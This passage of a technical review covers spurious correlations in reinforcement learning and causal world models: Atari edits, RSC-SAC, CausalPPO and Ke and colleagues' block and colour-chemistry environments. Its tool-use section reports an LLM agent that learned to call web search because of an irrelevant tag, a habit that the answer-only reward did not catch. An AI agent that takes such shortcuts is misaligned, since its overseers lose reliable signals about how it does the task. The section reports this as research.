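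For Atari, the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong, the policy then did as well as one trained without the printed action. To see what the policy was ignoring, the researchers replaced the numbers it had marked as irrelevant and turned the result back into an image. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, but the printed digit changed. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring points.

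The method needs each input to represent a single variable. When the researchers deliberately mixed the variables of the hill-climbing task together, its reward dropped from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They also added every misleading input themselves, but similar problems can occur without this. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* mentions driving policies that receive the car's speed as an input and learn that a stopped car stays stopped.

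### Correlations between parts of the state

The correlation between coin and wall was perfect and easy to describe. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies correlations that come from a hidden common cause. For example, human activity makes traffic heavy by day and light at night. A self-driving car that observes only brightness and traffic may treat one as a sign of the other, then fail when a big event makes traffic heavy at night.

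The researchers built eight tasks, four in the driving simulator Carla and four with a robot arm in Robosuite. The table gives test rewards for SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and for their own method, RSC-SAC. A value of 1 equals SAC's reward in the unchanged environment.

| Task | In training | At test | SAC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | Swapped | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.99 ± 0.11 |
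| CarType | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | Swapped | 0.63 ± 0.14 | 1.03 ± 0.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrian crosses on green | Crosses on red | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 1.04 ± 0.02 |
| Behavior | The other car speeds up | It slows down and blocks the way | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.09 |
| Lift | Green cube on the left, red on the right | Swapped | 0.58 ± 0.13 | 0.98 ± 0.04 |
| Wipe | Slant of the dirt matches the side a cube is on | Swapped | 0.16 ± 0.20 | 0.85 ± 0.12 |
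| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | Opposite sides | 0.26 ± 0.12 | 0.77 ± 0.20 |
| Door | Low handle on a near door, high on a far one | Swapped | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.61 ± 0.17 |

RSC-SAC breaks the correlations during training. It takes a recorded state and replaces the value of one variable with its value from another state that differs a lot in that variable but little in the rest. This can produce a green cube on the right, for example. A learned model with its own causal graph predicts what would happen next, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and generated data. Some swaps will also break genuine causal relations, and the policy becomes too cautious to work if more than about 80% of its data is generated.

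Adding random noise to the states in training is no substitute. One such method scored 0.31 on Lift, well below plain SAC. The test moves one variable a long way in a meaningful direction, rather than moving every variable a little as noise does.

The eight tasks don't all test the same thing. In Lift, colour is irrelevant, so the swap wouldn't affect a policy that had learned the right causes. In Stack, both positions matter, and the test uses a new combination of them. In Behavior, the mechanism itself changes because the other driver follows a new rule, so SAC's 0.13 there is weak evidence that it had relied on a spurious cue. The states are lists of 12 to 110 ready-made numbers, so the tasks don't test whether a policy can find the variables in an image.

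### The worst-group gap

An average over all test episodes can hide a failure that occurs only where the cue misleads. A common remedy is to sort the episodes into groups by the correct response and the irrelevant cue, and then to look at the worst group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, take the following score from earlier work by Sagawa and colleagues:

Δ = R_max − R_avg

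Here R_avg is the average error over all episodes, and R_max is the error in the group where it is highest.

In an invented driving task, the right speed depends on the traffic, not the brightness. Out of 10,000 episodes, 9,600 follow the usual pattern. Policy A estimates the traffic partly from the brightness, while policy B ignores the brightness but drives slightly worse.

| Group | Episodes | Failures, policy A | Failures, policy B |
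|---|---|---|---|
| Day, heavy traffic | 4,800 | 96 (2%) | 288 (6%) |
| Night, light traffic | 4,800 | 144 (3%) | 288 (6%) |
| Day, light traffic | 200 | 40 (20%) | 14 (7%) |
| Night, heavy traffic | 200 | 140 (70%) | 16 (8%) |
| All | 10,000 | 420 (4.2%) | 606 (6.1%) |

A is the better driver on average error, but its worst-group gap is 70 − 4.2 = 65.8 percentage points, compared with 8 − 6.1 = 1.9 for B.

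The gap has to be read alongside the error rates, because a policy that fails half the time in every group has a gap of zero. The gap also depends on the mix of episodes. With equal numbers in all four groups, A's average error would be 23.75% and its gap 46.25 points, even though it would drive exactly the same way. The evaluator also has to know which cue to sort episodes by, and needs episodes from every group. Ordinary CoinRun levels always put the coin at the end, so someone has to make levels that put it elsewhere.

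### A shortcut that one method cannot see

In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent sees the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The full score in the standard version is 500. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues wrote a wrapper, code around the game, that adds eight more numbers to these four. The added numbers carry a signal about the best action during training but are pure noise at test time.

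The study compared ordinary PPO, which sees all twelve numbers, with CausalPPO, a version that sees only the original four. The gap in this study is the training score minus the test score, not the worst-group gap.

| Version | PPO, training → test | CausalPPO, training → test | Reported gap reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 → 15 | 500 → 500 | 100% |
| Longer pole | 460 → 23 | 487 → 487 | 99.9% |
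| Heavier pole | 490 → 14 | 346 → 347 | 99.8% |

The result for ordinary PPO shows that a policy can come to rely on the extra numbers and fail, even though it could have learned to balance the pole without them. CausalPPO's scores of 500 and 487 show that the four original numbers are enough in two of the versions.

We can learn almost nothing about CausalPPO from the gap reduction. Only the eight extra numbers differ between training and test, and CausalPPO never receives them, so its two scores can differ only by chance. A policy that pushed the cart at random would also have no gap, and would show the same reduction of about 100%. The feature-importance chart shows CausalPPO relying only on the original four numbers, which also follows from the design.

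Da Costa Cunha and colleagues acknowledge that CausalPPO ignores the spurious features by construction. But someone had to specify which features were spurious, and in a real problem that's the hard part. To test whether a method can identify them on its own, one would give it all twelve numbers without labels. CausalPPO would then be a useful reference for what a learner could achieve if it dropped the right inputs.

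With the heavier pole, CausalPPO scored 346 in training, while ordinary PPO with the shortcut scored 490, so CausalPPO's performance isn't an upper limit. Removing a misleading input prevents one kind of mistake, but the agent still has to learn the task.

### Tools chosen because of a tag

Yang and colleagues applied the same design to a language model acting as an agent. They trained it to answer questions using two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter, and rewarded it for correct final answers. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. They added irrelevant text to every question of one kind. In one run, each factual question began with a tag that looked like a web index label.

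At test time, the model received each mathematics problem twice, once with the tag and once without. Nothing else about the problem changed, so the difference in how often the model searched the web measures the tag's effect. The Atari edits rarely allow such a clean comparison. The training problems come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of school mathematics problems.

| Text attached in training | Search rate on DeepMath, with → without | Search rate on GSM8K, with → without |
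|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% → 2.7% | 40.1% → 0.9% |
| Instruction on how to mark the final answer | 23.4% → 1.7% | 9.5% → 0.0% |
| Tag reading "reference" | 9.5% → 1.8% | 21.3% → 1.2% |

Models that had trained on the same questions without the added text showed differences of at most 1.8 percentage points.

A score based only on answers could easily miss this. With the web-index label, searches on GSM8K rose by 39.2 points but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the model can search, ignore what it finds and still solve the problem. The reward used in training had the same limitation. The answer-marking instruction lowered accuracy on GSM8K more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

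The reverse experiment mostly failed. Yang and colleagues attached programming-style text to the mathematics problems, but this had little effect on how often the model used Python for factual questions. They think the model never learned that using Python helps, because its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%.

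To check, they swapped the texts. Search-style text on the mathematics problems still produced no shortcut, and programming-style text on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. A shortcut therefore seems to appear only when the model has learned to use a tool well, and it is much stronger when the text suggests that tool. This conclusion rests on one task the model learned and one it didn't, so something else about mathematics or Python could be responsible.

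If competence causes the failure, a weak agent can pass such a test only because it has not learned enough to be misled. It might fail after more training, so the test would have to be repeated as the agent improves.

Yang and colleagues also suppressed the habit by having a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary. The agent lost half a point for each unnecessary call and earned one point for a correct answer. The effect of the added text on searching then shrank to 0.3 points or less, and the agent stayed about as accurate on the mathematics problems. Unlike CausalPPO, the agent could still see the misleading text. But the judge had been told that a web search is unnecessary for a mathematics problem, so the agent did not have to work out for itself that the text was irrelevant.

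## Block pushing and colour chemistry: environments with an adjustable causal graph

When an agent stops scoring after researchers alter an Atari game or move the coin in CoinRun, the researchers learn that it relied on whatever they changed. They can't check the rest of what it learned, because nobody has the game's full causal graph. Ke and colleagues instead chose a causal graph first, then built small environments that follow it. The agent sees only images, so it has to find the objects and work out how they affect one another.

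The block-pushing and colour-chemistry environments were designed to meet four requirements: the agent can act, it has to find the variables in images, the experimenter can change the causal graph, and there are tests on unfamiliar situations and on tasks that need a good world model. Datasets of questions about videos often involve complex physics, but they don't let the learner act. CoinRun, Atari and Meta-World do, but the experimenter can't adjust their causal graphs. If a learner does badly there, the reason may be the number of variables, a hidden common cause or a long chain of effects, and the experimenter can't tell which from the score.

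Ke and colleagues kept both environments very plain for this reason. Objects sit on a 5 × 5 grid, which the agent sees as a 50 × 50 pixel image. Each object has its own shape. The code lets a researcher set the number of objects and, in the second environment, the number of colours and the kind of graph.

### What the experimenter can vary

The number of possible graphs grows rapidly with the number of objects. The graphs here are acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start. Two objects allow three such graphs: no arrow, or one arrow in either direction. Three objects form three pairs, each with the same three options. That makes 27 combinations, but two are loops, so 25 graphs remain. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* gives 543 graphs for four objects, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 quintillion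 for ten. These counts show how many wrong answers the data must rule out, but they don't directly measure how hard the task is for a neural network, which does not try graphs one by one.

The density of arrows and the length of the cause-effect chains matter too. Ke and colleagues use three kinds of graph to vary them. In a *chain*, each object affects the next one. In a *collider*, several objects all affect one final object. In a *full graph*, each object affects every later one. With five objects, they compare as follows:

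| Graph | Arrows | Longest path of effects | Other objects that a random intervention can change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 4 arrows | 2 |
| Collider | 4 | 1 arrow | 0.8 |
| Full | 10 | 4 arrows | 2 |

The chain and the collider have the same number of arrows, so density can't explain a difference in score between them. An intervention reaches equally far in the chain and the full graph, so comparing those two shows more about the effect of density.

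The experimenter can also change how random the effects are and how much the agent sees of the property that determines them. Each of the two environments covers a different part of this list.

### Heavier blocks push lighter ones

In the physics environment, each block has a different weight. The agent chooses a block and pushes it up, down, left or right, so five blocks give it 20 possible actions. If the block runs into a lighter one and the cell beyond is empty, both move. If it runs into a heavier one, neither moves.

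*Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019) introduced a similar block world in which a block stays put when another is in its way. Giving the blocks different weights puts them in a causal order. An arrow from one block to another means that the first can move the second when they are next to each other. Each block has an arrow to every lighter one, so there are three arrows for three blocks and ten for five.

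The graph in this environment is therefore always a full graph. The experimenter can add blocks or change which ones are heavy, but cannot turn the graph into a chain or a collider. An agent that already knew the pushing rule would have only 120 possibilities to consider instead of 29,281, one for each ordering of the five blocks by weight, but the agent does not start with that rule.

Ke and colleagues made three versions, which differ in how a block's appearance relates to its weight:

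| Version | What the weight goes with | What the agent can tell about a new block |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The shade of a single colour, with darker blocks heavier | Its weight, from the shade |
| Unobserved | The colour, in an arbitrary order and with no fixed link to shape | Its weight, if the colour is familiar |
| FixedUnobserved | Both the colour and the shape | Nothing, if both are new |

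Only the Observed version allows zero-shot transfer to new shades. Suppose an agent has trained with light, medium and dark blue blocks and then meets a shade between light and medium. If it has learned that darker means heavier, it can predict that the new block will push the light one and be stopped by the medium one. An agent that had memorised each pair of shades separately would predict the behaviour of the training blocks just as well, but would have no basis for predicting that of the new one.

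The Unobserved version has no such order to learn. Red blocks may be heavier than green ones and lighter than blue ones, but an agent cannot infer from this how heavy purple blocks are, and would have to push one against others to find out. The agent should still be able to handle a new shape in a familiar colour.

The FixedUnobserved version is easier in one respect, because the agent can ignore colour and remember each shape's weight. It may not even need to recognise the shape of the block it pushes, since each block number in the action always refers to the same shape.

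The names "Observed" and "Unobserved" can be misleading. No version displays the weight itself, and in all three the agent can infer it from the colour once it has learned the link. The three versions test whether an agent can learn an invisible property from its effects, which is an easier problem than confounding. None of them has a hidden common cause like the patients' ages in the clinic example.

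### One colour changes others

The chemistry environment lets the experimenter choose the causal graph, either by specifying any acyclic graph or by having the program generate one at random. Objects stay in place during an episode. The agent picks an object and gives it a new colour, and the objects that depend on it may then change colour too. The name is a loose analogy with chemical reactions.

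Every dependent object has a *conditional probability table*, which lists the chance of each colour given the colours of its direct causes. Here is an invented table for an object with one cause, using three colours:

| Colour of the cause | Chance of red | Chance of green | Chance of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Blue | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose five objects form the chain A → B → C → D → E, this table applies to every arrow, and all five objects are red. The agent sets B to green. This cuts the arrow from A to B, so B turns green regardless of the table. A stays red because the arrow does not run backwards. The environment then draws a new colour for C from the green row, most likely blue. If C turns blue, D's colour comes from the blue row and will probably be green. If D turns green, E's colour comes from the green row and will probably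 be blue.

The most likely arrangement is therefore red, green, blue, green, blue, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. A model that had the exact graph and table would still be wrong almost half the time if it had to name one arrangement. If the large entries in the table were 0.98 instead of 0.8, it would be right 94% of the time. Ke and colleagues can adjust this *skewness* of the tables, and a prediction score means little unless the reader knows how they set it.

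The same objects can also form a collider, in which A, B, C and D all point to E. Setting B to green leaves A, C and D red. Only E gets a new colour, which depends on all four causes together. If E's table gives blue a probability of 0.8 for this combination, the most likely arrangement from A to E is red, green, red, red, blue, with a probability of 0.8.

Setting E changes nothing else in either graph. In the chain, E's colour is good evidence about D's, so a model that had learned only which colours go together might wrongly expect D to change too.

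Ke and colleagues expect colliders to be easier because an intervention affects at most one other object. But E's table in the collider needs a row for every combination of its four causes' colours. With five colours, that is 5⁴ = 625 rows, compared with five rows for each dependent object in the chain. The collider has shorter paths than the chain but a larger table for E, so comparing the two does not perfectly isolate the effect of path length.

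In the static setting, objects have the same positions in every episode, so the agent can identify each one by its position or its shape. In the dynamic setting, positions vary between episodes and only shape identifies an object. The graph and tables can be identical in both settings, so researchers can compare a model's results across the two to see how much of its difficulty comes from recognising objects.

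The whole cascade happens in a single step, even when the causal chain is long. Ke and colleagues call this a major limitation, because real effects often come much later than their causes. An agent can't use these environments to learn which of many earlier actions produced a late effect.

### Four kinds of world model

Ke and colleagues used the environments to compare four families of world model. Each has an encoder, a transition model that works on the encoder's codes, and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. They differ mainly in whether they use a separate code for each object.

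An *autoencoder* compresses the image into one list of numbers, and its transition model updates the entire list at once. A *variational autoencoder* does the same, except that its encoder outputs a probability distribution over such lists, which training keeps close to a standard bell curve. Ke and colleagues call both monolithic. A large enough monolithic network could represent any interaction among the objects, but nothing in its design encourages it to represent each object separately or to apply what it learns about one pair of objects to another.

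The *graph neural network* is Kipf and colleagues' model, C-SWM. It has a code z_i for each object i and computes a message for every ordered pair of objects. It then adds up the messages that reach each object and uses the total to update that object's code:

e_ij = f_edge(z_i, z_j)

Δz_j = f_node(z_j, a_j, Σ_{i≠j} e_ij)

Here e_ij is the message from object i to object j, a_j is the action applied to object j, and Δz_j is the predicted change in object j's code. The functions f_edge and f_node are small neural networks shared by all objects, so what they learn about one pair can carry over to another. In Kipf and colleagues' block world, no block pushes another, so each object needs only its own action. When blocks can push each other, information about the action must also reach the block being pushed.

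Ke and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe these pairwise relations as undirected. Kipf and colleagues' formula takes the two objects in order, so the message from a heavy block to a light one can differ from the message in reverse. But the network connects every pair in both directions and has to learn which messages to ignore. It also calculates all the changes from the old codes in one round of messages. In the colour chain, D's new colour depends on C's new colour, so the network has to compute a sequence of effects in one step.

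The *modular network* also has one code per object, but it predicts each object's next code from the codes of all the objects together. This lets it represent directed effects, where A influences B but B does not influence A, and effects that depend on several objects jointly, such as E's colour in the collider. In principle, its design suits the chemistry environment best. But it is still trained to predict, and it does not output a list of arrows that could be read as its causal graph.

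### Reconstructing images or telling states apart

Ke and colleagues trained every family in two ways, so that they could separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of its training. One objective is *likelihood*, which penalises a model for giving the true next image a low probability:

L = −log p(o_{t+1} | o_t, a_t)

They first trained the encoder and decoder to reproduce images, then trained only the transition model. In a variant, they then adjusted all three parts together.

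The weakness of this objective is that it weights all pixels equally, whatever their causal importance. One grid cell covers 100 of the 2,500 pixels, or 4% of the image. A model that draws a block in slightly the wrong shade incurs only a small penalty, even though the shade determines which block moves in the Observed version. Kipf and colleagues give a similar example from Atari, where a model trained on pixels may fail to capture a bullet because it is so small.

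The *contrastive loss*, which Ke and colleagues took from C-SWM, compares codes instead of images:

L = d(z_t + T(z_t, a_t), z_{t+1}) + max(0, 1 − d(z̃, z_{t+1}))

T is the transition model's predicted change, d is the squared distance between two codes, and z̃ is the code of a state picked at random from the recorded experience. When each object has its own code, d is the average over the objects. The first term pulls the prediction towards the code of the true next state. The second pushes the random state's code away from that code until d is at least 1. For example, if d from the true code is 0.05 for the prediction and 0.4 for the random code, the loss is 0.05 + (1 − 0.4) = 0.65.

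Without the second term, the encoder could reach zero loss by giving every image the same code. The term forces the encoder to give different states distinguishable codes, but the model never has to reconstruct the image, so it can drop details that don't help with prediction. It may also drop a detail that matters only occasionally, if random states are easy to distinguish without it.

### Three tests in place of a graph comparison

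Ke and colleagues chose not to compare each model's causal graph with the true one because the four model families here have no explicit graph. Even a model that learns a graph may number the objects differently from the experimenter. Five objects can be matched to five codes in 120 ways, and no matching is correct if a code mixes two objects.

Testing every possible intervention would avoid the need for a graph, but it would involve more than 127 million cases, even without colour changes. Five blocks on 25 cells have 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 arrangements, or about 6.4 million, and each allows 20 actions. Ke and colleagues therefore propose three tests that can each replace part of the comparison.

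**Predicting random interventions.** The models train on 1,000 episodes of 100 frames, in which an agent acts at random. They must then predict 1, 5 and 10 steps ahead in 10,000 new ten-frame episodes from the same environment, again with random actions.

Random actions test some causal relations more than others. If five blocks are placed randomly on the grid, only about 13% of pushes send one block into another, and in half of those cases the pushed block is the heavier of the two. A model that ignored weight and predicted that every collision stops both blocks would still be right about at least 93% of single pushes. Over ten steps, a heavy block has more chances to move a lighter one, so longer predictions are a better test of whether a model has learned the effect of weight.

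In the static chemistry environment, five objects with five colours can produce only 5⁵ = 3,125 different images, far fewer than the 100,000 frames in the training data. The test episodes are new, but most of their images probably appeared in training, so a model could do well by memorising what usually follows each image and action.

In **zero-shot transfer**, the test environment's causal graph differs from the training graph but shares something with it. The main example is the Observed physics environment with new shades. This is a stronger test of whether a model has learned a general rule, although it tests only one rule, and that rule has a visible cue. The same test would not work for a new object in the chemistry environment with an arbitrary table, because the object's appearance would not show where it belongs in the graph.

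The agent sees the current image and a goal image, and has a fixed number of steps to make them match. In the physics environment, it must move blocks to the right cells. In the chemistry environment, it must get objects to take on the right colours. The sparse reward is 1 if the agent reaches the goal, and otherwise a final reward that depends on how far it fell short. The dense reward comes at every step and depends on the remaining difference.

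Ke and colleagues freeze the trained world model and train a *reward predictor*, R, on top of it. The agent uses the world model to predict the next code ẑ(a) for each possible action a, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward:

a_t = argmax_a R(ẑ(a), z_goal)

They argue that a good reward predictor is possible only if the frozen model has captured important parts of the causal graph. The test at least checks whether the predictions are good enough to act on, which a ranking of codes can't show.

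This planner is *greedy* because it considers only the immediate reward. Suppose that A is the only object in the colour chain that doesn't match the goal. Correcting A may change B, C, D and E, so a greedy planner may not do it even with a perfect world model. A planner that looked further ahead would correct A first and then fix the others in order, which takes at most five actions. Ke and colleagues also report the success of random play and of a policy that always takes the best greedy action. A world model's score should be compared with both, because some of its failures may come from the planner.

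They also train PPO on the same tasks, either from scratch or starting with a world model's encoder. PPO does not plan with the transition model, so any benefit from the encoder would show that it had learned a useful description of the image, but not that the world model had learned what causes what.

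## What the block and chemistry experiments found

Ke and colleagues tested their four families of world model mainly by measuring how well each model predicted the next state and how often a simple planner reached a target using those predictions. Models that did well on one test often did badly on the other, and the prediction score had a serious flaw.

### Scoring a prediction by its rank

The models predict a code for the next state. Errors in these predictions can't be compared directly across models, because a distance of 0.3 between two codes may be tiny in one model and large in another. To avoid this problem, the researchers take a large store of codes from real states, including the state that actually came next, and sort them by their distance from the prediction. The true next state's rank is its place in that order.

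*Hits at rank 1* (H@1) is the share of test cases in which the true next state comes first. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) is the average of one divided by the rank. Suppose that the true state ranks 1st, 1st, 2nd and 5th in four tests:

H@1 = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5

MRR = (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/2 + 1/5) / 4 = 0.675

MRR gives some credit for a near miss, whereas H@1 counts only first place. Ke and colleagues multiply both scores by 100. For models with a decoder, they also report reconstruction error, the difference between the predicted image and the true one. To predict ten steps ahead, a model works from its own earlier predictions, so small errors can build up.

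### A near-perfect score without learning any arrows

In the first chemistry experiments, the causal graph stayed the same but the objects started each episode in random positions. The models' ranking scores were very good, but their reconstructed images were poor and the planner rarely reached its targets. Ke and colleagues found that a model could rank almost perfectly without learning anything about which object affects which.

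The reason is that object positions are almost always enough to identify the true next state among the stored candidates. Objects never move during an episode of the chemistry environment, so the next state has the same objects in the same cells as the current one, while states from other episodes almost never do. Five objects can occupy the 25 cells in about 6.4 million ways, so if the store holds one state from each of the 10,000 test episodes, there is only about a 0.16% chance that another state has the same arrangement. A model that recorded positions, predicted no change and ignored colour, the only thing the causal graph controls, would still rank the true next state first about 99.8% of the time.

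The researchers then fixed the positions across episodes, so that only colour distinguished one state from another. The ranking scores fell sharply. In the collider, where several objects affect one final object, H@1 had been almost perfect with changing positions, but no model scored above 21 with fixed ones. Success at reaching targets, however, was far higher with fixed positions.

Ke and colleagues took the drop in ranking scores as confirmation that the models had not learned the causal structure. The comparison shows that the earlier high scores were not evidence of causal knowledge, but the later low scores are harder to interpret because the colour changes are partly random. Even a model with the exact graph and probability tables would often predict the wrong colours.

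Ties may lower the scores further. Five objects with five colours in fixed positions can produce only 3,125 different images, so a store of 10,000 states must contain many duplicates. If the images were equally common and the test broke ties at random, even a model that always predicted the right image would rank the true state first only about 30% of the time. The effect disappears if the test counts a tie as correct. An H@1 of 21 could therefore be out of a maximum of about 30 or of 100, depending on how the scoring code handles ties.

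The block-pushing environment has a milder form of the original flaw, because blocks also start each episode in random positions. A single push moves at most two blocks by one cell, so the next state usually resembles the current state far more than any other state in the store does. With five blocks, a model that predicted no movement could probably score close to 100 on one-step predictions. The contrastively trained modular model scored at least 99.7 in all three versions of the five-block environment, but this is very weak evidence of what it had learned.

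### Three blocks and five

Predicting ten steps ahead is a better test, because the model has to track many moves. The table gives ten-step H@1 for the models that Ke and colleagues trained with the contrastive loss, which compares codes instead of images. It leaves out the variational autoencoder because they trained it only with likelihood. A block's weight corresponds to its shade in the Observed version, to its colour in Unobserved, and to both colour and shape in FixedUnobserved.

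| Version | Blocks | Autoencoder | Graph network | Modular network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 3 | 34.4 ± 8.4 | 72.1 ± 39.6 | 90.6 ± 6.9 |
| Observed | 5 | 44.7 ± 32.4 | 50.1 ± 9.9 | 52.4 ± 4.0 |
| Unobserved | 3 | 13.9 ± 7.6 | 17.7 ± 7.0 | 31.0 ± 10.9 |
| Unobserved | 5 | 22.9 ± 5.5 | 55.1 ± 11.8 | 50.9 ± 4.7 |
| FixedUnobserved | 3 | 43.7 ± 26.3 | 28.1 ± 35.2 | 66.1 ± 20.3 |
| FixedUnobserved | 5 | 72.0 ± 26.4 | 88.8 ± 18.7 | 93.4 ± 2.9 |

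Ke and colleagues conclude that larger graphs are much harder to learn. Their main example is the modular network in the Observed version, whose score falls from 90.6 with three blocks to 52.4 with five. They write that almost all models show a similar pattern, but in the other two versions, all six averages are higher with five blocks than with three.

The store of candidates could explain much of this. Three blocks have only 13,800 possible arrangements, so if the store holds 10,000 states and we ignore colour, any particular wrong arrangement has about an even chance of being in it. A prediction that puts one block a single cell out of place will therefore often match a wrong candidate exactly. With five blocks this almost never happens, so the same mistake usually does not lower H@1. H@1 should not be compared between environments with different numbers of objects unless the test corrects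 for this. Since the effect raises five-block scores relative to three-block scores, the modular network's drop in the Observed version is probably real, and the true drop may be larger.

The block numbering also makes prediction harder. In the Observed and Unobserved versions, the blocks present are numbered from heaviest to lightest in the agent's list of actions, so a model has to identify which block the agent is about to push before it can predict anything. In the Observed version, the heaviest block is the darkest. In the Unobserved version, the model has to learn how all the colours rank by weight, because a green block may be number 1 in one episode and number 2 in the next, when a heavier red block is present.

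Models usually failed to learn this ranking, so Ke and colleagues added FixedUnobserved, where each number always goes with the same shape. A low score in the Unobserved version may therefore mean that the model didn't know which block the agent was pushing, even if it knew that heavy blocks push light ones. In the published version of the study, Ke and colleagues leave this out and describe block numbers as fixed across episodes in every environment.

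The training loss mattered at least as much as the type of network. With three blocks in the Observed version, the modular network's ten-step H@1 was 36.7 ± 9.9 after likelihood training, 48.7 ± 16.2 after likelihood training followed by joint fine-tuning of all its parts, and 90.6 after contrastive training. The graph network scored 6.4 ± 3.5, 8.2 ± 7.2 and 72.1 in the same order. The autoencoder did best with likelihood training and joint fine-tuning, at 52.0 ± 4.1, and worst with the contrastive loss. The variational autoencoder never scored above 1.3.

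### Blocks in new shades

The zero-shot test uses the Observed version with new shades. A model that has learned that darker blocks are heavier should handle these shades. The table shows how ten-step H@1 changed for the contrastively trained models, with the spread of the new score.

| Blocks | Autoencoder | Graph network | Modular network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.4 → 18.9 ± 4.6 | 72.1 → 44.5 ± 21.9 | 90.6 → 45.8 ± 3.2 |
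| 5 | 44.7 → 34.6 ± 21.1 | 50.1 → 55.3 ± 12.1 | 52.4 → 55.6 ± 5.7 |

With three blocks, the modular network lost half its score. It had evidently not learned a rule that worked reliably for new shades, although its encoder may have had trouble with the unfamiliar images. With five blocks, neither the modular network nor the graph network lost any of its score.

Ke and colleagues report that both kinds of structured model beat the monolithic ones by a significant margin here. The averages support this for contrastive training, although the autoencoder's spread with five blocks overlaps both of the others, but not for likelihood training. With likelihood training and three blocks in new shades, the autoencoder scored 10.7 ± 1.2, the modular network 10.8 ± 2.9 and the graph network only 3.6 ± 0.7.

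The five-block result is some evidence that these models learned a general rule about shade. A model that kept moving the wrong block would probably be far off after ten steps, so it needs some information about how the new shades are ordered. But it needs that order mainly to identify the agent's block, since weight affects the outcome of few random pushes. It could identify the block without learning that heavy blocks push light ones. Reaching targets with blocks in new shades would have been a more demanding test, but the study's tables give planning results only for the ordinary environments.

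### Good predictions and failed plans

In the planning test, the agent picks the action whose predicted result gets the best score from the reward predictor. The table shows the percentage of ten-step targets that the contrastively trained models reached. Random play reached almost none. A policy that always took the best immediate action reached 98% in every version, so looking only one step ahead does not explain the models' failures.

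| Version | Blocks | Autoencoder | Graph network | Modular network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 3 | 2 ± 0 | 66 ± 43 | 7 ± 5 |
| Observed | 5 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 1 ± 1 |
| Unobserved | 3 | 1 ± 1 | 0 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| Unobserved | 5 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| FixedUnobserved | 3 | 36 ± 31 | 19 ± 37 | 70 ± 43 |
| FixedUnobserved | 5 | 3 ± 1 | 68 ± 34 | 63 ± 27 |

The first row has the clearest mismatch between H@1, the percentage of cases in which a model ranked the true state first, and the percentage of targets reached. With three blocks in the Observed version, the contrastive modular network had an H@1 of 90.6% but reached 7% of the targets. The graph network had a lower H@1, 72.1%, but reached 66%. A modular network with adjusted likelihood training had an H@1 of 48.7% but reached 15 ± 6%, about twice as many targets as the contrastive version.

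If the reported spreads are standard deviations across training runs, the graph network's average of 66 with a spread of 43 can't come from runs that all did moderately well. It is about what we would see if two thirds of the runs were nearly perfect and the rest failed almost completely. Its ranking scores, 72.1 ± 39.6, have the same pattern. So the graph network probably learned the environment well in some runs and hardly at all in others, and another set of runs could give a very different average. The evidence for the modular network's mismatch is stronger, because its ranking scores were consistently high and its success rates consistently low.

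In the Observed version with five blocks, no model reached more than about 1% of the ten-step targets, although the contrastive models still had ten-step H@1 scores of 45 to 52. In the Unobserved version, the best result was 3% with three blocks and 1% with five.

FixedUnobserved was much easier for the structured models, which reached about two thirds of the targets with five blocks. It differs from Unobserved only in the fixed link between shape and weight and the simpler numbering that comes with it, so identifying the right block must have been a large part of the problem. H@1 and planning success were mismatched in this version too. With three blocks, an autoencoder with adjusted likelihood training had the best ten-step H@1, 90.6 ± 1.0, but reached only 18 ± 2% of the targets, while the contrastive modular network had an H@1 of 66.1 and reached 70%. Ke and colleagues point out this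 case. They also say that the graph network planned much better than the autoencoder despite a lower rank, but the contrastive version of the graph network reached 19 ± 37%, which is no real difference.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that planning needs more precise predictions than ranking does. For ranking, a prediction only has to be closer to the true state than to states from other episodes, most of which have every block somewhere else. The planner has to choose between actions whose results may differ only in the position of one block by one cell. Mistakes also accumulate over ten choices. In the Observed version with three blocks, the modular network reached only 54 ± 13% of targets that were a single step away, compared with 22% for random play.

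The reward predictor could also explain the low success. It has to read the positions of the blocks from the world model's code, and a code that distinguishes states well can still make the distance to a target hard to work out. Ke and colleagues argue that a good reward predictor requires a world model that has captured the causal graph. Even if that is true, a bad reward predictor does not show that the graph is missing. Giving the reward predictor the code of the true next state, instead of the model's prediction, would help locate the problem. If success stayed low, the predictions could not be the main cause.

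The prediction scores were not always consistent with each other either. In the Unobserved version with five blocks, adjusting all parts of the modular network together improved its ten-step pixel reconstruction error from 0.49 to 0.36 but worsened its ten-step ranking score, H@1, from 31.7 to 4.4.

Ke and colleagues found some correlation between ranking and planning for the modular and graph networks in the three-block Observed version, but not consistently elsewhere. They recommend testing world models on tasks as well as on predictions.

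### Chains, colliders and full graphs

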